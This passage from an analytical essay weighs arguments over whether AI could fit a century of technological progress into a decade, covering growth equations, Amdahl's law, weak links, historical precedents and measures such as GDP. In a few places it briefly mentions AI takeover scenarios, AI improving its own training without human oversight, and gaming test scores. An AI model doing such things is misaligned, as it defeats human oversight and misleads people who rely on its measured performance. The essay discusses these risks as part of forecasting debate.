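If effort grows by 4 percent a year, the two effects balance when technology grows by 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4/2.4). Technology here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. At that rate, it rises about 3.5-fold in a hundred years, which MacAskill and Moorhouse count as a century of progress.

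To fit the same rise into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Because of duplication, this takes 21.5 times (10^(1/0.75)) as much effort from the start. Effort then has to grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4 percent to keep up with the harder problems. That multiplies it by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort grows smoothly instead of starting with a jump, it has to double roughly every year, which is an increase of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

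In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power for running models doubles each year. AI effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation exactly from the present level of human effort gives about a 33-fold improvement, or 280 years of progress.

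The paper raises the requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment. It then compares this with growth of at least ten billion-fold in AI effort, but its table gives ten million-fold for the conservative scenario. In that scenario, growth exceeds the requirement by a factor of 1,000, not a million.

That margin depends heavily on the equation relating research effort to progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favourable model, credited to Phil Trammell, in which the speed of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. The reasoning is that a huge research workforce soon finishes the work that can be done in parallel, and the rest depends on experiments that must be run in sequence. Ten million times as much effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, but effort reaches that level only at the end of the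 decade. If it grows steadily until then, progress averages about seven times its old speed, and the decade brings about 70 years of progress at the old rate. This model also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that on these assumptions their case is no longer clear.

Their growth rates date from early 2025. Newer figures would have to be drastically lower to change the result of the main equation, which only requires AI effort to double about once a year. New data could more easily change the date of parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited an estimate that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, which suggested that AI would handle many month-long tasks within three to six years. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days,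 and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put it at about four months. The accelerated decade may therefore begin sooner than MacAskill and Moorhouse expected, but neither figure shows how much progress it would contain.

### When part of the work does not speed up

Research also involves waiting for cells to grow, patients to recover and builders to finish a machine. A simple formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, shows how much these bottlenecks matter:

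overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI does 80 weeks of the work 100 times as fast. Those 80 weeks shrink to 0.8, the other 20 remain, and the project takes 20.8 weeks. It runs about 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not push the factor above 5. A tenfold speed-up requires at least 90 percent of the work to accelerate.

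The table applies the formula to four projects that each take ten years without AI. The shares are invented.

| Project | Share of the work that runs 100 times faster | Overall speed-up | New duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in pure mathematics | 99% | 50 | 2.4 months |
| Mixed laboratory project | 80% | 4.8 | 2.1 years |
| New drug | 30% | 1.4 | 7 years |
| Particle accelerator | 20% | 1.2 | 8 years |

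Mathematicians need almost no experiments, so the same AI could help them far more than it helps drug developers. Amodei writes that particle physicists already have many theories but lack the data to choose between them. He isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, studied these differences in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). To predict how AI will affect a research field, he asks what share of the field's tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. In a 2026 talk, *AI in Research & Development*, he compared research to a corridor of closed doors. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, which is like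 labelling many of the doors at once. But somebody still has to find out which materials are useful and develop those into products.

The share of the work AI can speed up also varies within a field. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are rare. They also find that AI helps more with design than with choosing questions.

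### Jones's weak links

The growth economist Charles Jones calls tasks of this kind "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. He points out that the computers on people's desks are now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who had foreseen that increase in 1970 would have predicted that the American economy would keep growing at 2 percent a year.

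Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the largest possible gain from automating some tasks without limit while the others stay the same:

largest gain = (1/(1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where the share is the automated tasks' part of total cost. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which is more pessimistic. With that value, unlimited automation of a third of the economy would raise output by only 18 percent.

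When MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment, they assume that thinking makes up 70 percent of research. The table applies the Jones and Tonetti formula to that share.

| σ | Largest gain in research output | Share of research that AI must automate for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 times | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 90% |
| 0.75 | 37 times | 54% |
| 1 | no limit | any share |

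MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation in which σ is 1, which means that enough additional thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. Their allowance for physical limits therefore raises the effort needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, but cannot make it impossible. If σ is instead 0.5 and the missing 30 percent never speeds up, no amount of AI effort will produce a tenfold acceleration. The two sides therefore disagree much more about σ than about how quickly AI will improve.

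Jones and Tonetti's evidence for a low σ comes from the whole economy, and a research field may be more flexible. Their reconstruction of past automation also relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", a chatbot's estimates of which tasks machines took over and when. By that reconstruction, 87 percent of productivity growth in American business since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. AI may be able to take over many tasks that computers could not, so the experience with computers doesn't show that AI will be equally limited.

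The two economists simulate both possibilities. In what they call a continuation of historical patterns, economic growth rises slowly from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In what they call a break with the past, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Even then, growth only approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, about five times today's rate. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

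Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the version of Jones's fastest scenario that the post discusses. The difference is mainly due to Bayesian Investor expecting automation sooner. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), expects growth to accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

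### Getting around slow experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also make the slow part of research more productive. If experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing, designing and analysing the best ones. In the drug example from the table, researchers would have to learn roughly seven times as much from each year of trials as before for the whole project to run ten times as fast.

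This is plausible for some drugs. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. A trial of a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks a highly effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. If trials in the example took one year instead of seven, the project would run almost ten times as fast.

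A treatment for ageing is a much harder case because its benefits take decades to appear. To test one sooner, researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts how long a patient will live, but they may first have to observe how long patients live to establish that the sign is reliable.

Simulations could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention materials science, robotics and the study of how the body processes drugs. But a simulation can replace an experiment only if scientists already understand the system well enough to model it. Amodei warns that some systems are so chaotic that even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.

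Researchers can also run more experiments at once. Suppose a field starts ten times as many drug projects, but each still takes seven years. For the first seven years, new drugs appear at the old rate, and then they appear ten times as fast. The first decade brings 37 years of progress (7 + 3 × 10). With a one-year delay, it would bring 91. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such lags could postpone the accelerated decade by a few years, but don't think the lags would prevent it.

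Automated laboratories would help run all these experiments. Robots working around the clock could handle samples for 168 hours a week, about four times as long as one shift of technicians working 40 hours, but the cells in the samples would still grow at their usual speed.

These replies are strongest for the early stages of research, where scientists can choose among many experiments and run them side by side. That supports Amodei's claim about new tools and techniques in biology. The replies are much weaker for treatments that researchers can judge only after years of use, so some items on his list could arrive decades after the others.

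### Asymmetric acceleration

If every process in history, including human thought, ran ten times as fast, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. An aircraft crosses the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

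A sped-up Cuban Missile Crisis would be more dangerous only if Kennedy still thought at normal speed. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine technology developing over a full century while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Voters, courts and governments would have a tenth of the time to deal with the same inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration.

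Speeding up desk work also changes the order in which inventions arrive. For example, a new weapon might take 20 years to develop, with 90 percent of that time spent on desk work, while a vaccine against it might take 15 years, with 30 percent spent on desk work. At the old pace, the vaccine arrives five years before the weapon. If AI does all the desk work 100 times as fast, the weapon takes 2.2 years and the vaccine 10.5, so the weapon arrives more than eight years before the vaccine.

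The mix of progress across fields also changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow fields don't prevent a century of progress in a decade, because the total depends on the average across fields. That much progress could occur even if medicine and particle physics stood still, provided mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced far enough. Suppose technology consists of ten equally important fields, two of which run 50 times as fast while eight continue as before. The average speed is then 10.8 times the old one, so a decade brings 108 years of progress, although eight of the ten fields advance only ten years. If advances in the fast fields are useless without matching advances in the slow ones, the overall speed-up is only 1.24 times, by Amdahl's law.

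"A century in a decade" therefore doesn't specify how much each field would advance. It could mean a hundred years of progress in medicine and energy technology, or several centuries of progress in mathematics and software but only ten ordinary years in medicine. The two outcomes would be very different for patients, for example. To plan, a government needs a separate forecast for each field, including how long its slowest steps will take.

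## Deciding whether past technologies are a fair comparison

Even a separate forecast for each field starts from how fast that field advanced in the past, and human researchers set that pace. If AI takes over much of their thinking, the old rate may come from a process that no longer exists. Some writers therefore give little weight to earlier technologies. Others answer that enthusiasts also called the internet economy of the late 1990s an exception to the old rules.

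### A change in what drives progress

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that progress would become much faster once something more intelligent than people was driving it. He compared this to the step from evolution to human thought. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because a new trait is tested only by whether the animals that have it survive. People can imagine the results of a plan and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines able to run these mental tests much faster would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

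The comparison is good evidence that a better search method can speed up adaptation enormously, but weaker evidence about what happens when the same method runs faster. Vinge recognized this difference, and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight.

He did use the past record to estimate when the change would come. Because computer hardware had improved steadily, he concluded that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. This fits his argument, because human engineers would keep the hardware trend going until machines replaced them. We can use a past rate to help predict when its cause will change, even if we can't use it to predict what happens afterwards.

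Vinge also predicted that, as the change approached, automation would reach higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. If the change was not coming, he expected hardware performance to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips. That happened only partly. Processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, but the number of transistors on a chip kept rising. The continued rise hardly proves him right, since larger teams with better design software could have sustained it without any machine becoming intelligent.

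The human minds behind past progress worked at a roughly fixed speed, but their number grew, contrary to what people who make this argument sometimes say. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold in four decades, and writing, printing and computers let each researcher do more. The record therefore shows what happens when the supply of research grows by a few percent a year. But it contains no case in which the supply of research as a whole multiplied several times within a year.

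### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the same problem on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI could go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

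Hanson expected AI to start another of his growth modes, in which innovations spread and speed up the whole economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later dispute, describes this growth as decades of inventions, each building on earlier ones, as the steam engine built on gears and railways built on the steam engine.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought that if any small group could improve itself far beyond everyone else, this one had an excellent chance. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands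 of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that the loop in Engelbart's laboratory was too weak, because better software helped the engineers without improving their brains. He said the same of science and writing, which change what people think about but barely change the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code could also change the part that does the thinking. Yudkowsky therefore objected to plotting progress against time, and wanted to plot results against the amount of effective thought that went into them. A self-improving AI could keep the old relationship between thought and results and still advance far faster in calendar time.

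To show why the cause matters, he compared two possible inventions. If the next big one were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would double about every seven years. If it were a self-improving AI, he saw no reason why growth should stop at a doubling every month. Hanson's forecast gave the same figure for both, and Hanson replied that he had made it without assuming which invention would come next. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but the result is less useful to someone who already knows the invention is AI.

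Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account against history. As he understood it, a new kind of optimiser, such as natural selection or the human brain, should speed up growth most. Improvements to an existing optimiser, such as sex or writing, should matter less, and ordinary inventions least. The arrival of humans should then have sped up growth much more than farming or industry did, but in Hanson's data the three accelerations are of similar size. He added that writing appeared around the same time as farming but can hardly have caused it, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

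This counts against Yudkowsky's ranking, although the figures for early humans are very poor. His central claim is much more modest. He said that technology ought to advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, and he declined to say by how much. It is hard to dispute that progress would speed up, but the amount depends on bottlenecks such as slow experiments.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on growth rates than their rhetoric suggests. Hanson gave a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. They differed more about whether the acceleration would happen in one machine or across the economy. Years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still expected intelligence to advance through many small improvements, as organisms and industries do, and attributed human language and culture to several modest changes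 in the brain. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that the AI of the 2010s became more general, and did so earlier, than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, who expects AI to continue the hyperbolic growth of the past. Because companies compete, Christiano expects them to build and make money from an AI that is good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is superb at it. Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain eventually led to spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, whereas AI developers invest in that ability and so should find the intermediate steps.

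Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about economic growth. Christiano expects weaker AI systems to speed up growth visibly before more powerful ones arrive. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth stays at around 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds, so nobody would ever record a year of explosive growth. Ordinary growth figures are therefore not evidence against his view, and the view is very hard to test in advance.

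Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about a question that could be settled sooner, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores at that level. Because Yudkowsky had considered this at least twice as likely, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now, on this evidence alone, put the chance that he is the better guide at about two in three.

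But the bet was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, while the larger dispute is about how far one system could pull ahead of the others. The result fits Christiano's side of that dispute better, because two competing companies reached the same score within days of each other.

### Each comparison gives a different forecast

Anyone who wants to predict AI from history has to decide which history. The table gives the forecasts that follow from several choices.

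| Past case | What happened | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Economic growth rose over generations | Gradual acceleration, with decades to adapt |
| Electricity | Factory productivity surged about 40 years after the first power stations | A long delay, then a large gain |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight jumped in 1945, while world output did not | A sudden leap in one ability and an ordinary economy |
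| The human species | One species came to dominate the others | A new dominant kind of mind |
| Earlier prophecies of a new world | None came true, according to sceptics | Nothing unusual |

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky uses the term "reference class tennis" for an argument in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own, and no rule decides between them. He put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the origin of human design, while Hanson put it in a class with farming and industry. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the case they preferred.

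Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are sometimes the best guide available. For example, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before a deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they usually finished such work, they correctly said one day before. Past essays are a good guide here because a researcher can collect hundreds of them, the next essay resembles them about as much as they resemble one another, and students keep procrastinating for much the same reasons.

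Growth modes don't meet these conditions, because there have been only three or four of them, and the spread of farming differs from the evolution of animal brains at least as much as either differs from AI. Hanson replied that he had never meant his projection to end the discussion. He saw a choice between abstractions that economists had used on many problems and Yudkowsky's newer ones, such as "self-improving", which had no comparable record of success. It is fair to ask for such a record, but a concept that has worked well for human economies may still fail in an economy run by machines.

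Instead of choosing one precedent, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones for the way it spreads. Different features of AI can resemble different precedents, but the three comparisons don't give a rate of progress, because the nuclear case suggests a jump and the others suggest decades of change.

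Makrehchi also writes that history contains no true singularity, since societies eventually absorbed every upheaval. His examples run from the invention of writing to the internet. Humans did the inventing in all of them, so they aren't evidence of what happens when something else does. His examples also include the Columbian Exchange, the transfer of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. European states absorbed it, but many American societies collapsed, and claims that society adapted often describe only the societies that survived.

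### Checking the mechanism

A forecaster can get further by looking at what set the old pace than by debating which invention AI most resembles:

1. Name the mechanism that produced the past rate, including its slowest step.
2. Ask whether AI changes that mechanism, and which part of it.
3. State what people would observe early on if it did, before the overall rate moves.

The table applies these steps to three cases.

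| Past rate | What set the pace | What AI would have to do | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density doubling every two years | A growing number of engineers, and the time it takes to build factories | Take over most of the engineering | Density keeps doubling while chipmakers need fewer engineers |
| New drugs | Trials that last for years | Find drugs with much larger effects, or predict results without patients | Trials reach clear results with far fewer patients |
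| Electric power in factories | Owners slowly learning how to reorganise production | Fit into existing workplaces, or allow new firms to start without old habits | Young firms built around AI quickly take customers from older ones |

An early sign of a break has to track the mechanism behind progress more closely than the headline figure does. Chip design could become ten times faster while chip density kept doubling every two years, because companies would still be waiting for their factories. Anyone watching only density would miss the change. If AI designs chips but companies still need as many engineers as before to correct its work, the mechanism is largely intact, however impressive the designs look.

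Makrehchi proposes five signs of his own:

- Simple trends stop predicting how well AI systems perform.
- The systems improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits can contain it.
- Computing power, energy and data stop being scarce.
- Change overwhelms labour markets, schools and courts within months.

The sign about scarcity is useful because it refers to a cause. Predictability is a poor guide, since hyperbolic growth follows a simple formula right up to the point where it becomes infinite. Companies would probably hand over AI research to AI systems piece by piece, so improvement with no human oversight would appear only late in the process.

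### The case for a human pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential argument for continuity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" can include very important ones. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful applications and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They argue that invention may be very fast, but adoption will still happen only as fast as people and organisations can change.

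Electrification is the classic example of a technology that greatly raised productivity only after factories reorganized around it. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. When electricity arrived in the 1880s, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved them little. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around the shaft, but they had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and find out by trial which layouts were best. American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and better generators would not have shortened the wait much.

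Suppose a technology takes 5 years to invent, 10 to turn into products and 25 to spread, or 40 in total. If AI makes invention and development ten times faster, the total falls to 26.5 years (0.5 + 1 + 25), so the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast. New technologies might also appear ten times as often, but this helps only if firms can adopt many at once, and a factory that has to stop production to rebuild can't do so every few months.

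The history of economic growth also provides a strong argument for continuity and against Vinge's view. Human brains have changed little since long before farming, so faster thinking cannot explain why growth sped up so much with industry. People became more powerful through tools, knowledge and larger networks of specialists. If those mattered so much in the past, faster thinking alone may achieve less than Vinge expected, and people who use AI as a tool will also become more capable.

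Thinking speed may still have limited the pace of progress all along. Because it never varied in the record, it cannot explain past changes, and the record provides no data on what faster thinking would do.

AI may spread faster than electric motors did, partly because it runs on computers and phones that people already own, while electrification required new wiring and often new buildings. AI systems might also do part of the reorganising themselves, and a new company could start with AI workers instead of retraining human ones. Hospitals will still need to establish that a system is safe, and courts will still need to decide who is liable when it fails.

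The most serious objection to the comparison is that AI research may not need wide adoption. An AI company can use a new system in its own laboratory as soon as it works. If this makes the next system much better, a feedback loop could run for years while hospitals and factories are still adopting the old one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could improve that much in isolation, because developers learn what is wrong with a system when people use it for real work. That is plausible for a medical assistant but less so for software that writes and tests other software.

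Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of general AI existed, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. This narrows the dispute to whether and when developers can build it. Electrification is therefore good evidence about the adoption of today's systems, but weak evidence about systems that could do the work of adoption themselves.

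### Economists choose their precedents

In July 2026, more than 200 people, including economists, AI researchers and sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could be a break with earlier technologies (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). According to AP, some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. According to the statement, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution "over a vastly shorter time frame".

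Anton Korinek, who was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same precedents to argue for continuity. They think adaptation took decades because of how societies work, which AI will not change, whereas Korinek attributes the slow pace to the older technologies.

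The statement does not settle which of them is right. The four-sentence text asks for preparation rather than a slowdown, as IBTimes UK's *'AI May Give Us Only a Few Years'* explains. People with very different forecasts could sign it because it says only what "may" or "could" happen. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who had warned in 2024 against believing the hype about AI, signed it. Tom Cunningham, another organiser, compared the situation to driving in fog. The number of signatures is good evidence that leading economists take a very fast transformation seriously, but not that most of them expect one.

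In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Paul Krugman (2026) warns against relying on a single episode. He accepts that electrification is a good comparison, one which helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But he gives equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which was not driven by radical new technologies, and to the computer-driven boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which faded disappointingly early.

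The computer boom suggests that the payoff from a revolutionary technology can be brief as well as late. Someone who knows only electrification may instead conclude that such a technology always pays off if people wait long enough. The postwar boom shows that productivity can rise quickly without a revolutionary invention, so a future rise would not by itself prove that AI caused it.

### A dispute about history or about technology?

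Intelligent people who draw opposite conclusions from the same past may disagree about history more than about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) defend this view in *Making AI Inevitable*, which divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They argue that the camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology tends towards acceleration, steady growth or stagnation. They think science cannot prove any of the answers.

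In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal extraction, predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil later proposed a law of the whole universe based on a similar curve. His critic Theodore Modis prefers S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so Kurzweil and Modis can fit the same data and expect different futures.

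Yet observation does settle some of these arguments. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. He offered the number as a rough illustration, but it was wrong. Fisher and Severini themselves report that American use has since reached about 92 percent. Christiano and Yudkowsky likewise gave different odds on a mathematics contest that has now taken place, so their forecasts can be compared with the result.

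The question about biology also matters less to the speed of progress than it seems. A machine can design better chips whether or not it truly understands them. Whether innovation outruns its bottlenecks is also largely an empirical question. Fisher and Severini cite falling research productivity, which they say halves about every 13 years, as a problem for the transformationalists. But economists can measure both that fall and the growth in research effort that may offset it.

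Their description of the transformationalists fits Kurzweil much better than Yudkowsky. They write that anyone who expects AGI soon must believe that the historical process stays much the same and that exponential progress will continue. Yudkowsky expects a break because he thinks the process will change, and he refuses to extend Moore's law past that change. Vinge needed the hardware trend to hold only until machines took over.

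The thesis is right only that people start from different beliefs about how often history breaks from past patterns. Suppose a sceptic gives AI a 5 percent chance of ending the old pattern and an enthusiast gives it 50 percent. Both then see two independent results, each ten times as likely if the pattern is ending as if it is continuing. The sceptic should move to 84 percent and the enthusiast to 99 percent. Their philosophies of history explain nearly all of the initial gap and some of the gap that remains. But they can agree on which results would count as evidence only if they first agree on what produced the old pattern.

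## Choosing measures when the old ones stop working

People who agree about what drove past progress still need a way to measure future progress. Economic output is a natural place to test whether any measure will still work after the change, because economists use it to add up everything people produce, including goods that did not exist when the record began.

### New goods in a price index

Statisticians can't add loaves to computers, so they multiply each quantity by a price and add the values. They apply the same prices to both years to keep inflation out of the comparison. Suppose an economy makes 100 loaves and one computer in year 1, and 100 loaves and 20 computers in year 2. A loaf costs $1 in both years, while the price of a computer falls from $100 to $10.

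| Prices used | Output in year 1 | Output in year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $200 | $2,100 | 10.5 times |
| Year 2 | $110 | $300 | 2.7 times |

Both rows describe the same loaves and computers. A computer counts for 100 loaves at the old prices and for 10 at the new ones, so the choice of base year changes the growth rate almost fourfold. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two figures, here about 5.4, and update the prices every year to keep the two figures close. That works well while prices change slowly. If AI made some goods a thousand times cheaper within a few years while other prices stayed the same, the two figures would again differ widely.

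A completely new good is even harder to measure. If nobody sold computers in year 1, they had no price that year. Economists can use the lowest price at which nobody would have bought one, but they have to estimate it. If they estimate $100, the 20 computers add $2,000 to output, and if they estimate $1,000, they add $20,000. In practice, statistical agencies have often added a new product years after it went on sale, when much of the fall in its price had already happened.

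In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out how much this matters for lighting. He tracked the price of light itself, measured in lumen-hours, instead of the prices of candles, lamp oil, gas and electricity. To extend the record backwards, he burned firewood and lit a Roman oil lamp, and measured their light with a meter. A thousand lumen-hours, about what a candle gives off in 77 hours, cost around 40 cents in 1800 and about an eighth of a cent in 1992. Conventional price series for lighting rose three- to fivefold over the same period, so they overstated the 1992 price relative to 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand, or about 3.6 percent a year.

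Most of the error arose when one technology replaced another. When households switched from kerosene to electric bulbs, statisticians joined the new price series to the old one without recording a fall in price, although the same amount of light had become much cheaper. Nordhaus suspected similar errors across the economy, but his estimates for other goods were speculative.

The official figures missed nearly all of this progress in lighting, even though a common unit existed the whole time. A lumen from a bulb lights a page as well as a lumen from a candle. For AI, the closest equivalent is the falling price of running a model that reaches a given test score. It is a weaker measure because test scores, unlike lumens, can be gamed by training for the test.

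### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people worried about AI should care about the moment after which they can no longer do much to reduce the danger. A better price index would not resolve his objection, because world output might still be growing normally then. For example, a company could keep its best system for its own research instead of selling it, or a system could become good at hacking or persuasion before it made ordinary businesses more productive. In another essay that year, he described how Cortés and Pizarro, with a few hundred soldiers and many local allies, brought down empires of millions, which nobody could have foreseen from figures for world output.

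One reply is Christiano's view that weaker AI will visibly speed up growth before more powerful systems arrive. His view depends on companies selling what they build, but they don't sell all of it. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from a model it had not released, so mathematicians received the work without any customer paying for it.

Another reply is that Kokotajlo's preferred indicators, such as how seriously people take the risks and how many projects are near the lead, have no long record, so nobody can use them to compare AI with steam power. They may still be better warnings than GDP, and Kokotajlo makes a good case against waiting for GDP to accelerate before taking AI seriously. But GDP can still measure production even if it is a poor warning sign.

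### What Kuhn meant by incommensurable

The best-known argument that scientific progress has no common unit comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called theories on either side of a scientific revolution "incommensurable". After a revolution, scientists work on different problems, judge answers by different standards and use old words in new senses. Mass never changes in Newton's physics, but it can turn into energy in Einstein's. Asking how much more Einstein knew about mass than Newton is awkward, because the two men did not mean quite the same thing by the word.

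Kuhn borrowed the word "incommensurable" from geometry, where it describes the side and the diagonal of a square. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The diagonal is still about 1.41421 times as long as the side, and that ratio can be calculated to as many decimals as anyone wants. Kuhn made this point in a 1983 essay because critics kept reading him as saying that theories could not be compared at all.

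In a postscript written in 1969, Kuhn held that later theories are generally better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, which gives a standard for comparing them. But a new theory usually loses some of the old one's explanations. Eighteenth-century chemists explained why metals resemble one another by saying that they all contained phlogiston, and the chemistry that replaced theirs could not explain the resemblance for a long time. Suppose that a field could solve 60 of 100 known problems before a revolution, and afterwards can solve 55 of those 60, another 30 from the old list and 40 that nobody had thought of before. Its total on the old list has risen from 60 to 85. How much the 40 new ones add is a matter of judgement, but anyone who accepts the old list can still use it to compare the two periods.

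Mathematics is a good place to try this with AI because its problems keep their meaning. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1859.

### Papers became cheap in 2026

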